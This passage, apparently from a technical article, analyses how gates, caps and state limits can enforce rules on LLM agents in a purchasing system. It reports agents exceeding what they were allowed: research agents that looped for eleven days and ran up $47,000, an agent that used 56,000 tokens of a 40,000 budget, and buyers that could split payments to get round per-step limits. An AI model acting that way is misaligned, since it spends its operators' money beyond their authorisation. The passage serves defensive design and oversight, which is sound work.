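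Bank fees can make a gate fail this condition. Suppose the bank deducts a monthly fee of $50 without going through the gate. If the balance is exactly $2,000, the fee lowers it to $1,950 and breaks the floor. To prevent this, the gate has to block any transfer that would leave less than $2,050, which is a stricter rule than the company wanted. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the original, but it may forbid runs that the original allowed. Here the buyers lose the use of $50. This margin works only if the company can put an upper limit on the fees charged before staff top up the ledger.

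A gate that can add actions can enforce some deadlines it otherwise couldn't. If it may write the confirmation itself from the bank's receipt, it can do so shortly before the 24 hours run out, provided the receipt has arrived. This is enough if the confirmation only records that the money moved. But if the confirmation is supposed to show that a buyer checked the delivery, the gate would be recording a check that nobody made.

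### Can the gate observe what the rule depends on?

A gate can stop an action and still lack the information to decide whether it should. Let *O*(*h*) be what the gate can observe of a history *h*. Two histories with the same observations must lead to the same decision, because the gate has nothing else to go on. The gate can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if the following never happens:

*O*(*h*) = *O*(*h′*), but the rule permits action *a* after *h* and forbids it after *h′*

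In supervisory control, this condition is called observability. Alglave and Cousot (2026) give a closely related condition for AI agents in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. In their running example, an agent helping a user renew her passport checks the draft application and records that it is ready. The user then edits a required field, but the record of the successful check stays in the agent's context. A guard that observes only this record can't distinguish the draft that passed from the edited one.

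In Alglave and Cousot's framework, a sound guard accepts an observation only if every possible situation that matches it would pass the checks. If one matching situation would fail, the guard must refuse, even when the action would have been fine. The guard can avoid both wrong acceptances and wrong refusals only when situations that look the same call for the same decision. They take the list of possible situations as given. If the list omits a situation that can occur, the guard may accept an action that it should refuse.

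Adding observations can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the mail agent in the purchasing system writes to a supplier, "Can you deliver 500 units at $40 each?" The $40 may have come from a public price list or from a competitor's confidential quote. The email is the same in both cases, so a gate at the mail server needs a label showing the price's source to tell them apart.

Companies usually want to collect as little extra data as possible, but finding the minimum is difficult. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether a given number of observation services is enough is NP-complete, even when finite tables list every situation and observation, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An engineer can still check whether a particular set of observations is sufficient by looking for two situations that produce the same observations but require different decisions.

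### Several gates that each observe part of the system

A system with several gates can have all the information needed to enforce a rule even when no single gate does. For example, the company's two email gateways share a limit of 100 emails an hour, but each counts only its own. Suppose another email now arrives at gateway A.

| History | Forwarded by A | Forwarded by B | Next email through A |
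|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 39 | Permitted, total 100 |
| Second | 60 | 40 | Forbidden, total 101 |

Gateway A has a count of 60 in both histories, so it has to make the same decision in both. Forwarding the email breaks the limit in the second history, while blocking it stops a permitted email in the first. Gateway A could decide correctly if gateway B shared its count.

The observability condition is stricter when any gate on an action's route can block it alone. For every forbidden action, at least one gate that can block it must have enough information to rule out every history in which the action would be permitted. Only gateway A can block this email, so gateway A needs that information.

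Sometimes combining the gates' verdicts differently solves the problem. Suppose every email passes through two gates. One checks whether the sender has read confidential prices, and the other checks whether the recipient is outside the company. The rule forbids an email only if both are true. A gate that blocks emails on its own will also stop harmless ones, such as an internal email about the confidential prices. But if each gate reports a yes or no to a third component that blocks the email only when both answers are yes, the system enforces the rule exactly.

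A single yes or no from each gateway generally isn't enough to enforce the email limit. The gateways have to share their counts, or the company has to divide the allowance between them in advance and accept that one may run out while the other still has some left.

### Can software compute the condition?

The gate has to reach a verdict before an action can go ahead, so it needs a procedure that always finishes with the right answer. Ray extends Theorem 1 to gates that can run any program and finds that they can enforce a safety property exactly when a program can decide whether a finite trace violates it. Ligatti and colleagues require the same, and add that the rule must permit an empty run, because otherwise the monitor would have no valid output to fall back on.

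Most rules about amounts, payees and permissions pass this test easily, but rules that require predicting what a program will do may not. Suppose the company configures the gate to block any `run_code` call whose program would ever change the ledger. If we take any program that doesn't touch the ledger and add a final line that debits the ledger, the new program changes the ledger exactly when the original finishes. A gate that was always right could therefore determine whether any such program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

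The gate could instead block every program it can't prove harmless, but it would then block many harmless ones. Checking each write to the ledger as the program attempts it is usually better, because this doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

A monitor's memory can also limit which rules it can enforce. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires the monitor to store a number that keeps growing. He didn't expect this to matter in practice, because real security policies seem to need only modest storage. Agent systems may need somewhat more, since a separate spending limit for each supplier requires a separate running total for each.

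No exact procedure can check some conditions, such as whether an email pressures a supplier or reveals a price in different words. Theorem 1 can still be applied by taking the answer as an outside input, but its guarantee then holds only if that answer is always right. In practice the answer comes from a judge (a classifier or language model) that makes mistakes, so these rules need separate treatment. Whether software can analyse a complete set of rules in advance is another problem. A gate may be able to check every action against its rules even when no program can determine whether those rules would ever block anything.

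### Does the rule concern a single run?

All the rules so far judge each run by itself. A system complies with such a rule *P* when every run it can produce is in *P*. A hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are acceptable. It applies to the set of all runs the system can produce, so checking it may require comparing runs.

The standard example is non-interference, which requires that secret data have no effect on public output. For a system that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, the definition is:

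for all runs σ and τ in *S*, if their public inputs are the same, their public outputs are the same

The secret inputs may differ between σ and τ. Language-model agents can give different outputs for the same inputs, so a version for them would have to compare the range or probabilities of their outputs.

Two designs for the mail agent show why a gate can't enforce this. In one design, the agent reads a confidential quote and then asks every other supplier for a lower price, whatever the quote contains. In the other, it asks a supplier only if the confidential quote is lower than that supplier's price. If the quote is lower, both designs produce the same trace, in which the agent reads the quote and sends an email asking for a lower price. A supplier that knows how the agent works learns nothing from the email under the first design, but under the second it learns that someone has offered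 less. The designs differ in what the agent would have done with a higher quote, which the trace doesn't show.

Schneider makes the point more generally. If a rule judges runs one by one and a system complies, the system still complies after some of its runs are removed. But removing runs can make a system violate non-interference. Suppose an agent may send or not send the email whether the quote is low or high, so the email reveals nothing about the quote. If the runs in which it stays silent after a low quote and those in which it sends the email after a high one are removed, then whether it sends the email reveals whether the quote was low or high.

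A gate can still enforce a stricter rule about single runs. Schneider observes that monitors meant to prevent information flow do this: they enforce a policy that guarantees there is no flow but isn't equivalent to the absence of flow. The company could forbid outside email once an agent has read the quote or received anything derived from it. This rule would also block the harmless emails in the first design.

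Engineers can use tests to compare runs. They can run the agents many times, changing only the quotes, and compare the emails. Such tests can find a leak, but no finite number of them can prove that none exists. The same approach suits a rule that a supplier's nationality must not affect its chance of getting an order, because engineers can't tell from a single order whether the agents would have treated another supplier differently.

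### Eight purchasing rules

The table applies the five questions to eight draft rules. If an answer includes a condition, the company has to meet that condition before the gate can enforce the rule.

| Draft rule | Shows at a finite point? | Can the gate stop it? | Can the gate observe it? | Computable? | About single runs? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the supplier list | Yes | Yes | Enforce at `transfer` |
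| Keep at least $2,000 in the ledger | Yes | Yes, with a margin for bank fees | Yes, with the current balance and pending transfers | Yes | Yes | Enforce at the ledger |
| Send at most 100 emails an hour through both gateways combined | Yes | Yes | Only with a combined count | Yes | Yes | Share the counts or divide the allowance |
| Confirm every payment eventually | No | No, the violation is an omission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Require approval before payment, or add a deadline |
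| Confirm every payment within 24 hours | Yes | No, unless the gate can write the confirmation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Detect missed deadlines and alert staff |
| Send no outside email after reading confidential prices | Yes | Yes | Only with a record of what each agent has read or received | Yes | Yes | Enforce at `send_email` |
| Never start a program that would change the ledger | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the program and its inputs | No | Yes | Check each write to the ledger instead |
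| Never let confidential prices affect outside email | No, one run can't show it | It can block email, but can't identify the violations | No, it observes only the current run | Not from one run | No | Ban outside email after reading, and test by comparing runs |

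## Capping how much the agents do

A gate can enforce the limit of 100 emails an hour once it has a combined count from both gateways. The rule still needs to define when an hour begins and which agents share the limit.

### What to count, and for whom

| Quantity | What a cap on it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or model calls | Loops that repeat the same step | The cost of each call |
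| Language-model tokens | Long contexts and long answers | What the tools cost |
| Money | Total spending | Harm that costs nothing, such as a leak |
| Messages between agents | Agents that keep questioning one another | The length and content of each message |
| Running agents | The load at any one moment | Agents that finish and make room for others |
| Depth of delegation | Long chains of agents starting agents | Many agents started at the same level |

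No single quantity captures everything an agent does, so a company usually needs several caps at once. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each agent a contract with a separate budget for each resource, for example 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5 of external costs. The contract ends as soon as any budget runs out.

Each cap also needs a defined scope. A cap for each agent stops one buyer from using up everything. A cap for each task covers all the agents that work on an order, and a cap for each owner covers every task that a person or department has started. A cap for the whole system protects shared resources, such as the mail servers. A single email can count against all four caps, and the gate should allow it only if all four have room. The gate also needs its own record of who started which agent, because an agent could otherwise have its emails counted against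 someone else.

### When the hour begins

The simplest method is a fixed window, in which the count resets at the start of every clock hour. The mail agent can then send 100 emails at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00, so 200 emails leave within two minutes even though neither hour contains more than 100.

A sliding window covers the 60 minutes before each new email. The gate stores the time of every email it allows, discards times more than an hour old, and allows the new email if fewer than 100 remain. No 60-minute period can then contain more than 100 allowed emails, although all 100 could still go out in the same minute.

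A token bucket also limits bursts. The bucket holds up to *b* permits, which engineers call tokens although they have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. It gains permits at a rate *r* until it is full. Each email uses one permit, and an empty bucket means that the email has to wait or fail. For any interval of length *T*:

emails admitted ≤ *b* + *rT*

The bucket holds at most *b* permits at the start of the interval and gains at most *rT* more by the end. Each email uses one permit, so the agents can send at most *b* + *rT* emails in that time.

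A bucket of 100 emails refilled at 100 an hour allows up to 200 emails in an hour rather than 100, because the agents can empty a full bucket at once and then send 100 more as it refills. To keep every hour to 100 emails, the bucket size and the hourly refill must add up to no more than 100.

| Method | Most emails in any 60 minutes | Most emails in any two minutes | What the gate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
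| Fixed window, 100 per clock hour | 200 | 200 | One count and the current hour |
| Sliding window, 100 per 60 minutes | 100 | 100 | The times of up to 100 emails |
| Bucket of 100, refilled at 100 an hour | 200 | 103 | Permits left and the time of the last update |
| Bucket of 20, refilled at 80 an hour | 100 | 22 | Permits left and the time of the last update |

The smaller bucket prevents bursts, but it limits a busy mail agent to an average of 80 emails an hour. If the real limit is how many emails suppliers' spam filters will accept within a few minutes, the smaller bucket is probably a good choice despite the lower average. If the company has bought an allowance of 100 emails an hour, a sliding window leaves less of it unused.

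A rate limit doesn't cap total usage. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. That averages about $178 an hour, so a limit of $200 an hour might never have stopped them. A budget for the whole task would have stopped them because it doesn't refill.

### Why a cap on each agent is not enough

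Suppose each agent may send 10 emails an hour and start three other agents. One agent starts three, they start nine, and those start 27. There are now 40 agents, which can send 400 emails an hour without any of them exceeding its cap. In general, if every agent can start *m* others and delegation can go *d* levels deep, the number of agents can reach:

1 + *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵈ

Limiting only the depth *d* or only *m* leaves the other unlimited. A cap on how many agents run at once doesn't limit the total either, because new agents can replace those that finish. If eight agents run at a time and each lasts a minute, 480 agents can run in an hour and, at ten emails each, send 4,800 emails.

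The company can charge every agent's emails to one account for the task. Alternatively, it can require each new agent's budget to come out of its parent's. Ye and Tan use this second approach. If *R*ᵢ is the budget of child *i*, their rule is:

Σ *R*ᵢ ≤ *R*(parent)

The rule applies again whenever a child starts agents of its own, so the budgets can't grow as the chain gets longer. The parent can divide its budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each job, or by what each child requests. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10 to 15% for coordination and unexpected needs, and they return a child's unused budget to a common pool.

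The parent's own spending must also count against its budget. If the planner has a budget of $8,000 and has already spent $3,000, it can pass on only $5,000. The inequality for the children's budgets doesn't include the parent's spending, but Ye and Tan separately require that the total consumption of all agents stay within the system's budget.

They tested the scheme on 50 research topics. For each one, a researcher, an analyst and a report writer worked in sequence with a total budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total, as expected, since the software checks the sum when it allocates them. This doesn't show that the agents stayed within those budgets. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The overrun of 16,000 tokens exceeded the reserve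 of 10,000 to 15,000 that Ye and Tan's guideline would have set aside.

### Reserving before a call or counting after it

The agent could exceed its token budget because the monitor counted tokens after each call. A model provider reports a call's token total only when the call has finished, so the monitor can stop the next call but not the one in progress. If several agents work at the same time, each can have a call in progress when the budget runs out.

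The alternative is to reserve the cost before each call. The gate calculates the most that the call could cost, refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover that amount, and otherwise deducts it. When the call ends, the gate returns any unspent amount to the budget. Suppose the agents have spent $9.70 of a $10 budget, and the next call will probably cost $0.10 but could cost $0.50. A gate that counts costs afterwards would allow the call and risk a total of $10.20, while a gate that reserves them would refuse it, even though the total would probably have been $9.80.

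The guarantee holds if no charge exceeds its reservation and the gate keeps past charges plus open reservations within the budget. Both conditions are easy to meet for a transfer, because the buyer states the amount. For a model call, the gate has to estimate the input tokens, add the maximum answer length and apply the provider's prices.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, measured how much budget such estimates tie up. The default method, which adds a safety margin to an estimate based on the length of the request, reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5. A method that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Using the provider's own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added about one to two seconds to each call. A company with plenty of room in its budget can accept a crude estimate,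 but on a tight budget the same estimate will block calls that the company could have afforded.

Charges can still exceed reservations because providers bill for some models' hidden reasoning, which the limit on the answer doesn't cover. Khan puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. For these models, he recommends the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control.

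A provider may also report less usage than it bills for. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions for each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions exceeded the budget. When it reported a fifth of the true cost, all 1,000 did, by 138% on average. Comparing the gate's records with the real bill after every three calls cut the average overspend to 23%, but 593 sessions still exceeded the budget.

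### What a catalogue of overruns shows

Khan also collected reports of agents that had spent more than their users intended. He searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects on GitHub for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each project had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had received a complaint about costs. He kept 110 of 167 candidate reports, dating from 2023 to April 2026, and classed 63 of them as confirmed overruns. The others were 28 gaps that maintainers had acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

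Khan looked for failures in projects that already showed signs of them, so we can't use the catalogue to estimate how common overruns are. He also examined 20 projects chosen by popularity alone and found possible cases in 12, although only one person classified those reports.

The causes cover all 110 entries, not just the 63 confirmed overruns:

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
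| Costs that users couldn't see or measure properly | 22 |
| Contexts that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No suitable budget control | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the framework silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

These numbers are rough. Two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Many entries had more than one cause. In one, a framework ignored a setting meant to limit retries, so the entry fits under both retry loops and dropped settings.

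Counting calls is a poor substitute for counting cost, because one call can be very large. In one case in the catalogue, a component that only monitored an agent's work made a single model call of up to 2 million tokens. Khan found no case where developers had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it, but people rarely report overruns that were prevented.

To compare remedies, Khan reproduced one of the retry loops with a budget of two cents and ran it 30 times under each of six controls. Three were settings in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen that limit steps or turns. Two others tracked spending but checked it after each call. All five exceeded the budget in every run. The sixth, Khan's own program, reserves money before each call and stayed within the budget in every run.

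The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they are little more than one test of each control. Khan's program also stayed within budget in 160 runs that varied more. In a test with a single agent, a four-line counter that used the same estimates did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from reserving in advance rather than anything else in his program.

### Sharing one cap among several gateways

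If two email gateways both read a count of 99 and each allows one more email, the total reaches 101. With *k* gateways, it can reach 99 + *k*, which is *k* − 1 over the limit of 100.

Even this bound holds only if each gateway handles one email at a time and the counter adds every email correctly. If a gateway reads the count, adds one and writes the result back, two gateways can both read 50, send an email each and both write 51. If this happened every time, they would have sent 200 emails when the counter showed 100.

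The company can prevent this in three ways. A central counter can check the limit and count the email in one indivisible step. A lock can make each gateway wait its turn to read and update an ordinary counter. Or the company can split the cap in advance, so that each of two gateways can send 50 emails without contacting the other.

| Method | Capacity it wastes | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Central counter | None while gateways can reach it | A message to the counter for every email; all email stops if the counter fails |
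| Lock | None while the lock works | Gateways wait for one another; a crashed gateway may leave the lock closed |
| Equal shares | Up to (*k* − 1)/*k* of the cap, if all the demand reaches one gateway | Moving unused shares requires coordination |

Handing out the allowance in small blocks is a useful compromise. Suppose a central counter gives each gateway 10 emails at a time, and a gateway can request more only after using them. When the counter has none left and one gateway has run out, each of the others has at most 10 left. With two gateways, at most 10 emails go unused instead of 50, and each gateway contacts the counter once for every 10 emails.

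Khan tested the same problem with money. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, where one unit was worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the program estimated the cost at 31. Without a lock, all three agents checked the budget before any had recorded a charge, and they spent 69 units in all 30 runs.

With a lock and reservations, the first agent reserved 31 units and the program refused the other two agents. The first agent used only 23 units and the rest were refunded, so a second agent could have made its call if it had tried again. Equal shares of 20 units were too small for any agent to start. When Khan raised the budget to 100, each share covered the 31-unit estimate, and all three agents finished, using 69 units in total.

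Developers can forget the lock, so Khan wrote his program in Rust, a language whose compiler can stop code from copying or reusing a value. An agent that has passed on its budget can't spend it again, because code that does so won't compile. This protection works only within one running program, so it wouldn't help two gateways on separate machines.

### Keeping a budget intact through crashes and lost connections

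Separate machines also have to cope with lost replies. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a lost reply can push a system over its budget even when the budget was divided correctly. Suppose the planner in the purchasing system has a budget of two payments and assigns one each to buyers A and B. B pays its supplier. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The planner waits, concludes that A has failed and gives A's allowance to B, which makes another payment. A's payment then goes through, bringing the total to three.

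Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because until a reply arrives, the planner can't tell whether the bank never made the payment or made it and the confirmation is late.

In Zhu and Wang's scheme, every unit of budget is always in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Delegation moves units from one agent to another and never copies them. Suppose a buyer has $2,000 available and wants to place an order that may cost up to $800, depending on delivery charges:

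1. The buyer's account reserves $800 and stores a permanent record of the order with a unique key. This leaves $1,200 available.
2. Before the order leaves, the account moves the $800 into quarantine and signs an authorisation for that exact order.
3. The payment gateway checks the authorisation and the key. If it has already accepted an order with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying twice.
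4. If a verified receipt shows a charge of $760, the account commits that amount and makes the other $40 available again.
5. If no reply arrives, the $800 stays in quarantine.

Quarantined money becomes available again only after a receipt settles the charge or the gateway proves that the payment didn't happen and never will. If neither is possible, an administrator can mark the money as forfeited, so nobody can spend it under this budget. The scheme therefore prevents overspending but sometimes locks up money that the company never spent. A crash just after step 2 has this effect because the account doesn't show whether the order was sent.

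A buyer that has stopped responding may also come back. Before anyone can reuse its budget, the gateway raises a generation number and rejects new orders that carry the old number. This step, called fencing, doesn't cancel an order the gateway has already accepted, so the money for that order stays in quarantine until the result is known.

When a network failure separates two groups of machines, each group can spend only the units it already holds. Zhu and Wang prove that no system can offer more than this without risking an overspend. Suppose the budget has one email left, neither gateway owns it, and the two gateways lose contact. If the system must stay available, a gateway has to send the email when it alone receives a request. When both receive requests, neither can tell that the other has one, so both send and together they exceed the budget. The company has to assign the last email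 to one gateway in advance or accept that the gateways may refuse to send it.

The guarantees hold only if the payment gateway handles every payment, recognises repeated keys, enforces the maximum charge and reports results truthfully. If a bank issues receipts but can't recognise repeated keys, money for an uncertain payment may stay locked permanently. If the only evidence is an agent's own report, the scheme keeps the internal accounts consistent but can't guarantee what the agents really spent.

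Zhu and Wang checked small versions of the design by computer and deliberately crashed a two-process prototype. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried, and their tests caught a faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. They have not tested the design in a production system.

Zhu and Wang's scheme would be excessive for a cap of 100 emails an hour. It makes more sense for payments, where a duplicate is expensive and the company can afford to leave some money idle while it finds out what happened.

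### Choosing the number

A cap limits quantity, so it can't prevent the harm that one action does. A single email can reveal a supplier's confidential price, and stopping that email requires a veto. A cap on spending also doesn't keep the ledger's balance above a given level. That requires a limit on the shared state.

A cap that is too tight can also cause damage. If a buyer pays a deposit and then runs out of budget, the company may lose the deposit and still not have the goods. The gate can avoid this by reserving the cost of the whole order before it allows the first payment. It should also keep a small allowance for cancelling orders and reporting problems. Ye and Tan suggest telling agents how much budget they have left and warning them at a level such as 80%, so they can finish or stop in an orderly way. Models may not act on this information, so the hard cap is still necessary.

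One faulty or hijacked agent can also use up a shared cap and stop all the others. Limits on each agent, in addition to the limit on the total, help prevent this.

To choose a cap, the company can start with the most it is willing to lose before somebody steps in. Suppose nobody watches the agents for 12 hours overnight, and the company can accept a loss of $3,000. A bucket of $600 refilled at $200 an hour meets this limit, since 600 + 200 × 12 = 3,000. If the gate counts costs after each call, and up to *k* calls run at a time, each costing at most *c*, spending can exceed the cap by as much as *kc*, so the company has to lower the cap by that amount.

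The company then needs to know how much ordinary work requires. It can run the gate for a while in a mode that records what it would have blocked, and look at the most expensive tasks that were still worth completing. Averages are a poor guide because a few long runs can skew them. In Ye and Tan's test on 70 programming problems, agents without a token limit averaged 34,606 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 73,000.

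In the same test, agents limited to 50,000 tokens and three rounds used 3,461 tokens on average. They solved 52.9% of the problems, while agents with no token limit and up to six rounds solved 60%. The difference may be due to chance. Since average use was so far below 50,000 tokens, the limit on rounds and the budget reminders in the prompts probably had more effect than the token cap. Changing one limit at a time would show which saves money and which stops useful work.

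When ordinary work needs a larger budget than the company can afford to lose, no single cap can both allow the work and keep the possible loss acceptable. The gate can instead release the budget in stages and require a person to approve each stage after the first.

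## Limiting how shared state may change

Unlike a spending cap, a state-change limit applies to the ledger itself. The company can write such a limit in four ways.

### Four forms of limit

A permitted region is the set of values that the state may take. With the $2,000 floor, the region is every balance of $2,000 or more. The floor doesn't limit how fast the balance may fall, so a buyer could spend all $8,000 above it in a single payment.

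A maximum change per step limits how far one action can move the state. If no transfer may exceed $500, one payment with a misplaced decimal point can't empty the ledger. But a limit of *d* per step still allows a drift of *nd* over *n* steps. Sixteen transfers of $500 take the ledger from $10,000 to $2,000, and a seventeenth takes it below the floor, though each transfer obeys the limit. A buyer can also split a large payment into small ones to get around the limit.

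A maximum change per period limits the total change over a window of time, such as $3,000 in any 24 hours. Splitting a payment within the window no longer gets around the limit, but the balance can still fall from $10,000 to $1,000 in three days. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether refunds offset payments. If the buyers pay out $5,000 and receive $3,000 back on the same day, the payments exceed the limit, but the balance has fallen by only $2,000.

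A shrinking limit allows smaller changes as the shared state gets closer to a boundary. For example, if each step may spend at most 20% of the money above a minimum balance, the largest permitted payment falls as the balance does.

| Form of limit | Example on the ledger | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted region | Balance of at least $2,000 | Any balance below the floor | Spending $8,000 at once |
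| Maximum per step | $500 per transfer | One large mistaken payment | Any total, given enough transfers |
| Maximum per period | A fall of $3,000 in any 24 hours | A sudden large loss | A slow drift below the floor |
| Shrinking limit | 20% of the money above the floor per step | Crossing the floor, and large payments near it | Many steps in quick succession |

These forms work well together. A floor sets the lowest acceptable balance, and a limit per period gives staff time to notice a problem before the balance reaches the floor.

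### The barrier condition

Control engineers express the shrinking limit with a discrete-time control barrier function. This function, *h*, measures the distance to the limit and is zero or more throughout the permitted region. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition as:

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1

Here γ is the largest share of the remaining distance to the edge of the permitted region that one step may use. A smaller γ keeps the state further from the edge, and γ = 1 requires only that the next state stay within the region.

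With $10,000 in the ledger and a floor of $2,000, *h* is 8,000. If γ = 0.2, *h* must be at least 6,400 after the next payment, so the payment can be at most $1,600. The table shows what happens if the buyers always pay the maximum.

| Payment | Balance before | *h* before | Largest payment | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 8,000 | $1,600 | $8,400 |
| 2 | $8,400 | 6,400 | $1,280 | $7,120 |
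| 3 | $7,120 | 5,120 | $1,024 | $6,096 |

After *n* payments, *h* is at least 0.8ⁿ × 8,000, which is always positive, so the balance never reaches the floor. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves the general result with the same repeated multiplication, but one of its formulas uses γ for the share of *h* that must remain. Setting γ = 0.2 in that formula would allow a first payment of $6,400.

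*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that a controller that must choose its own action under this condition may face a hard optimisation problem. A payment gate has an easier task because it only has to check an amount the buyer has already named.

The condition has practical drawbacks. It blocks a legitimate invoice for $1,700 even when the company has $8,000 to spare. It also applies per step rather than per unit of time, so ten maximum payments in one minute would reduce *h* from 8,000 to about 859. To slow spending, the company can define a step as an hour and apply the condition to the total fall in that hour. Changes outside the gate's control can also break the condition. Once *h* is below 250, a $50 bank fee uses more than 20% of it, even if the buyers do nothing.

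### When several buyers act on the same reading

Suppose all six buyers read the $10,000 balance at the same moment. Each calculates that *h* is 8,000 and proposes a payment of $1,600. If the gate checks every proposal against that reading, all six pass. The first five payments reduce the balance to $2,000, and the sixth reduces it to $400.

The barrier condition fails much earlier than the floor. Two payments of $1,600 already lower *h* by 3,200 in one step, twice what the condition allows. The limit therefore has to bind the joint change. If *a*ᵢ is the payment by buyer *i* during a step, the rule is:

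*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₆ ≤ γ*h*

Equal shares of about $266 would leave money unused, as they do with a shared cap. The gate can avoid this by handling payments one at a time and keeping a running total for the step.

### The same fault in databases

Many databases use snapshot isolation, in which each transaction (a group of reads and writes that takes effect together) reads the data as it was when the transaction started. When the transaction tries to finish, the database rejects it if another transaction has meanwhile changed an item that it is also changing. This prevents lost updates. If two buyers both read a balance of $10,000, each pay $1,600 and try to write back $8,400, the database accepts only one of the writes.

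Snapshot isolation doesn't catch conflicts between transactions that change different items. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* gives the example of a list of tasks whose hours may total at most 8. Two transactions each find a total of 7 and add a one-hour task. They insert different rows, so the database accepts both, and the total becomes 9. Engineers call this write skew. Buyers cause it if each adds a new payment to a list instead of updating a shared balance.

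Current products still leave this problem to their users. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a distributed database that offers only snapshot isolation, because stricter checking would reject more transactions. The paper recommends that developers either lock the rows a decision depends on or design the tables so that any two transactions that could break a rule together must change the same row. For the ledger, every payment could update a single row that holds the balance.

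Agents that edit shared text need similar protection. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a race in which two agents read the same version of a text and both commit changes based on it. Its software prevents this by checking versions. Popular agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI don't check versions of shared text. A version check can't determine whether the resulting text makes sense.

The usual remedies for write skew are serial execution, locking and reservation. In serial execution, the system finishes one change before it checks the next. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that write skew can't occur in a design that processes agents' proposals one at a time, in any order. Locking and reservation work as they do for a shared spending cap.

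### Why locks are expensive for agents

A database transaction may take milliseconds, while an agent may reason for minutes between reading a value and acting on it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters with an example of two agents on a live cluster of servers. One repaired services that were running a faulty version of their software. The other copied the current version of one service to prepare a test release. The second agent read the version before the repair, and the first listed the services before the copy existed. Both reported success, but the test release still contained the faulty software. The agents never changed the same object, so dividing the objects between them would not have prevented this.

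The researchers compared several ways to coordinate agents on ten tasks of this kind:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | Fast | Only 13% of trials passed |
| Locks held until the agent finishes | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Check at the end and restart after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial; 1.83 times the tokens |
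| CoAgent | 1.4 times | Correctness within 5% of one agent at a time; 1.15 times the tokens |

CoAgent fixes an order for the agents at the start. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the software notifies the later agent, which decides whether its plan still works and repairs the affected steps. This saves a lot of repeated work, but CoAgent's guarantee depends on the model's judgement. In 5% of trials with an inexpensive model, notified agents misjudged whether a change mattered.

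That error rate is too high for a hard limit such as the floor. The purchasing gate can instead hold a lock only while it reads the balance, checks the payment and debits the ledger. Buyers can then reason for as long as they need without blocking one another. If the balance changes while a buyer is reasoning, the buyer may have to revise its order, but the balance still cannot fall below the floor.

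### Which rules survive without coordination

Some changes are safe even when the agents can't communicate. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) provides a test for this called invariant confluence. Two copies of the data start from the same valid state and change separately, each obeying the rule that defines a valid state. If merging the copies always gives a valid state, the operations need no coordination. Otherwise, no system can keep the rule, answer every request, bring its copies back into agreement and avoid coordination all at once.

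The floor passes this test for refunds, because adding money to two valid balances can't push the merged balance below $2,000. It fails for payments, as the two simultaneous $800 transfers showed. The table applies other results from Bailis and colleagues to the purchasing system.

| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| Order numbers are unique | An agent chooses a particular number | No |
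| Order numbers are unique | Each machine assigns numbers from its own range | Yes |
| Every order names a supplier in the records | Add an order | Yes |
| Every order names a supplier in the records | Delete a supplier | No |
| Every order names a supplier in the records | Delete a supplier and all its orders | Yes |

Avoiding coordination can make a system much faster. In one test on eight servers, Bailis and colleagues measured over 12 million single-item transactions a second without coordination and about 1.1 million with locks. Six buyers will never need that speed, but the test also shows which operations can continue during a network failure. The company can keep recording refunds at every site, but payments must wait unless each site has its own reserved money.

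The test protects only stated rules. If the company forgets to state that orders must name an existing supplier, the test will wrongly suggest that agents can delete suppliers freely. Bailis and colleagues recommend serial execution, or an equivalent, when developers aren't sure their list of rules is complete.

### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield is a gate that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Researchers developed shields largely for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. Penalizing unsafe actions makes them less common, but an agent still has to try some of them to learn.

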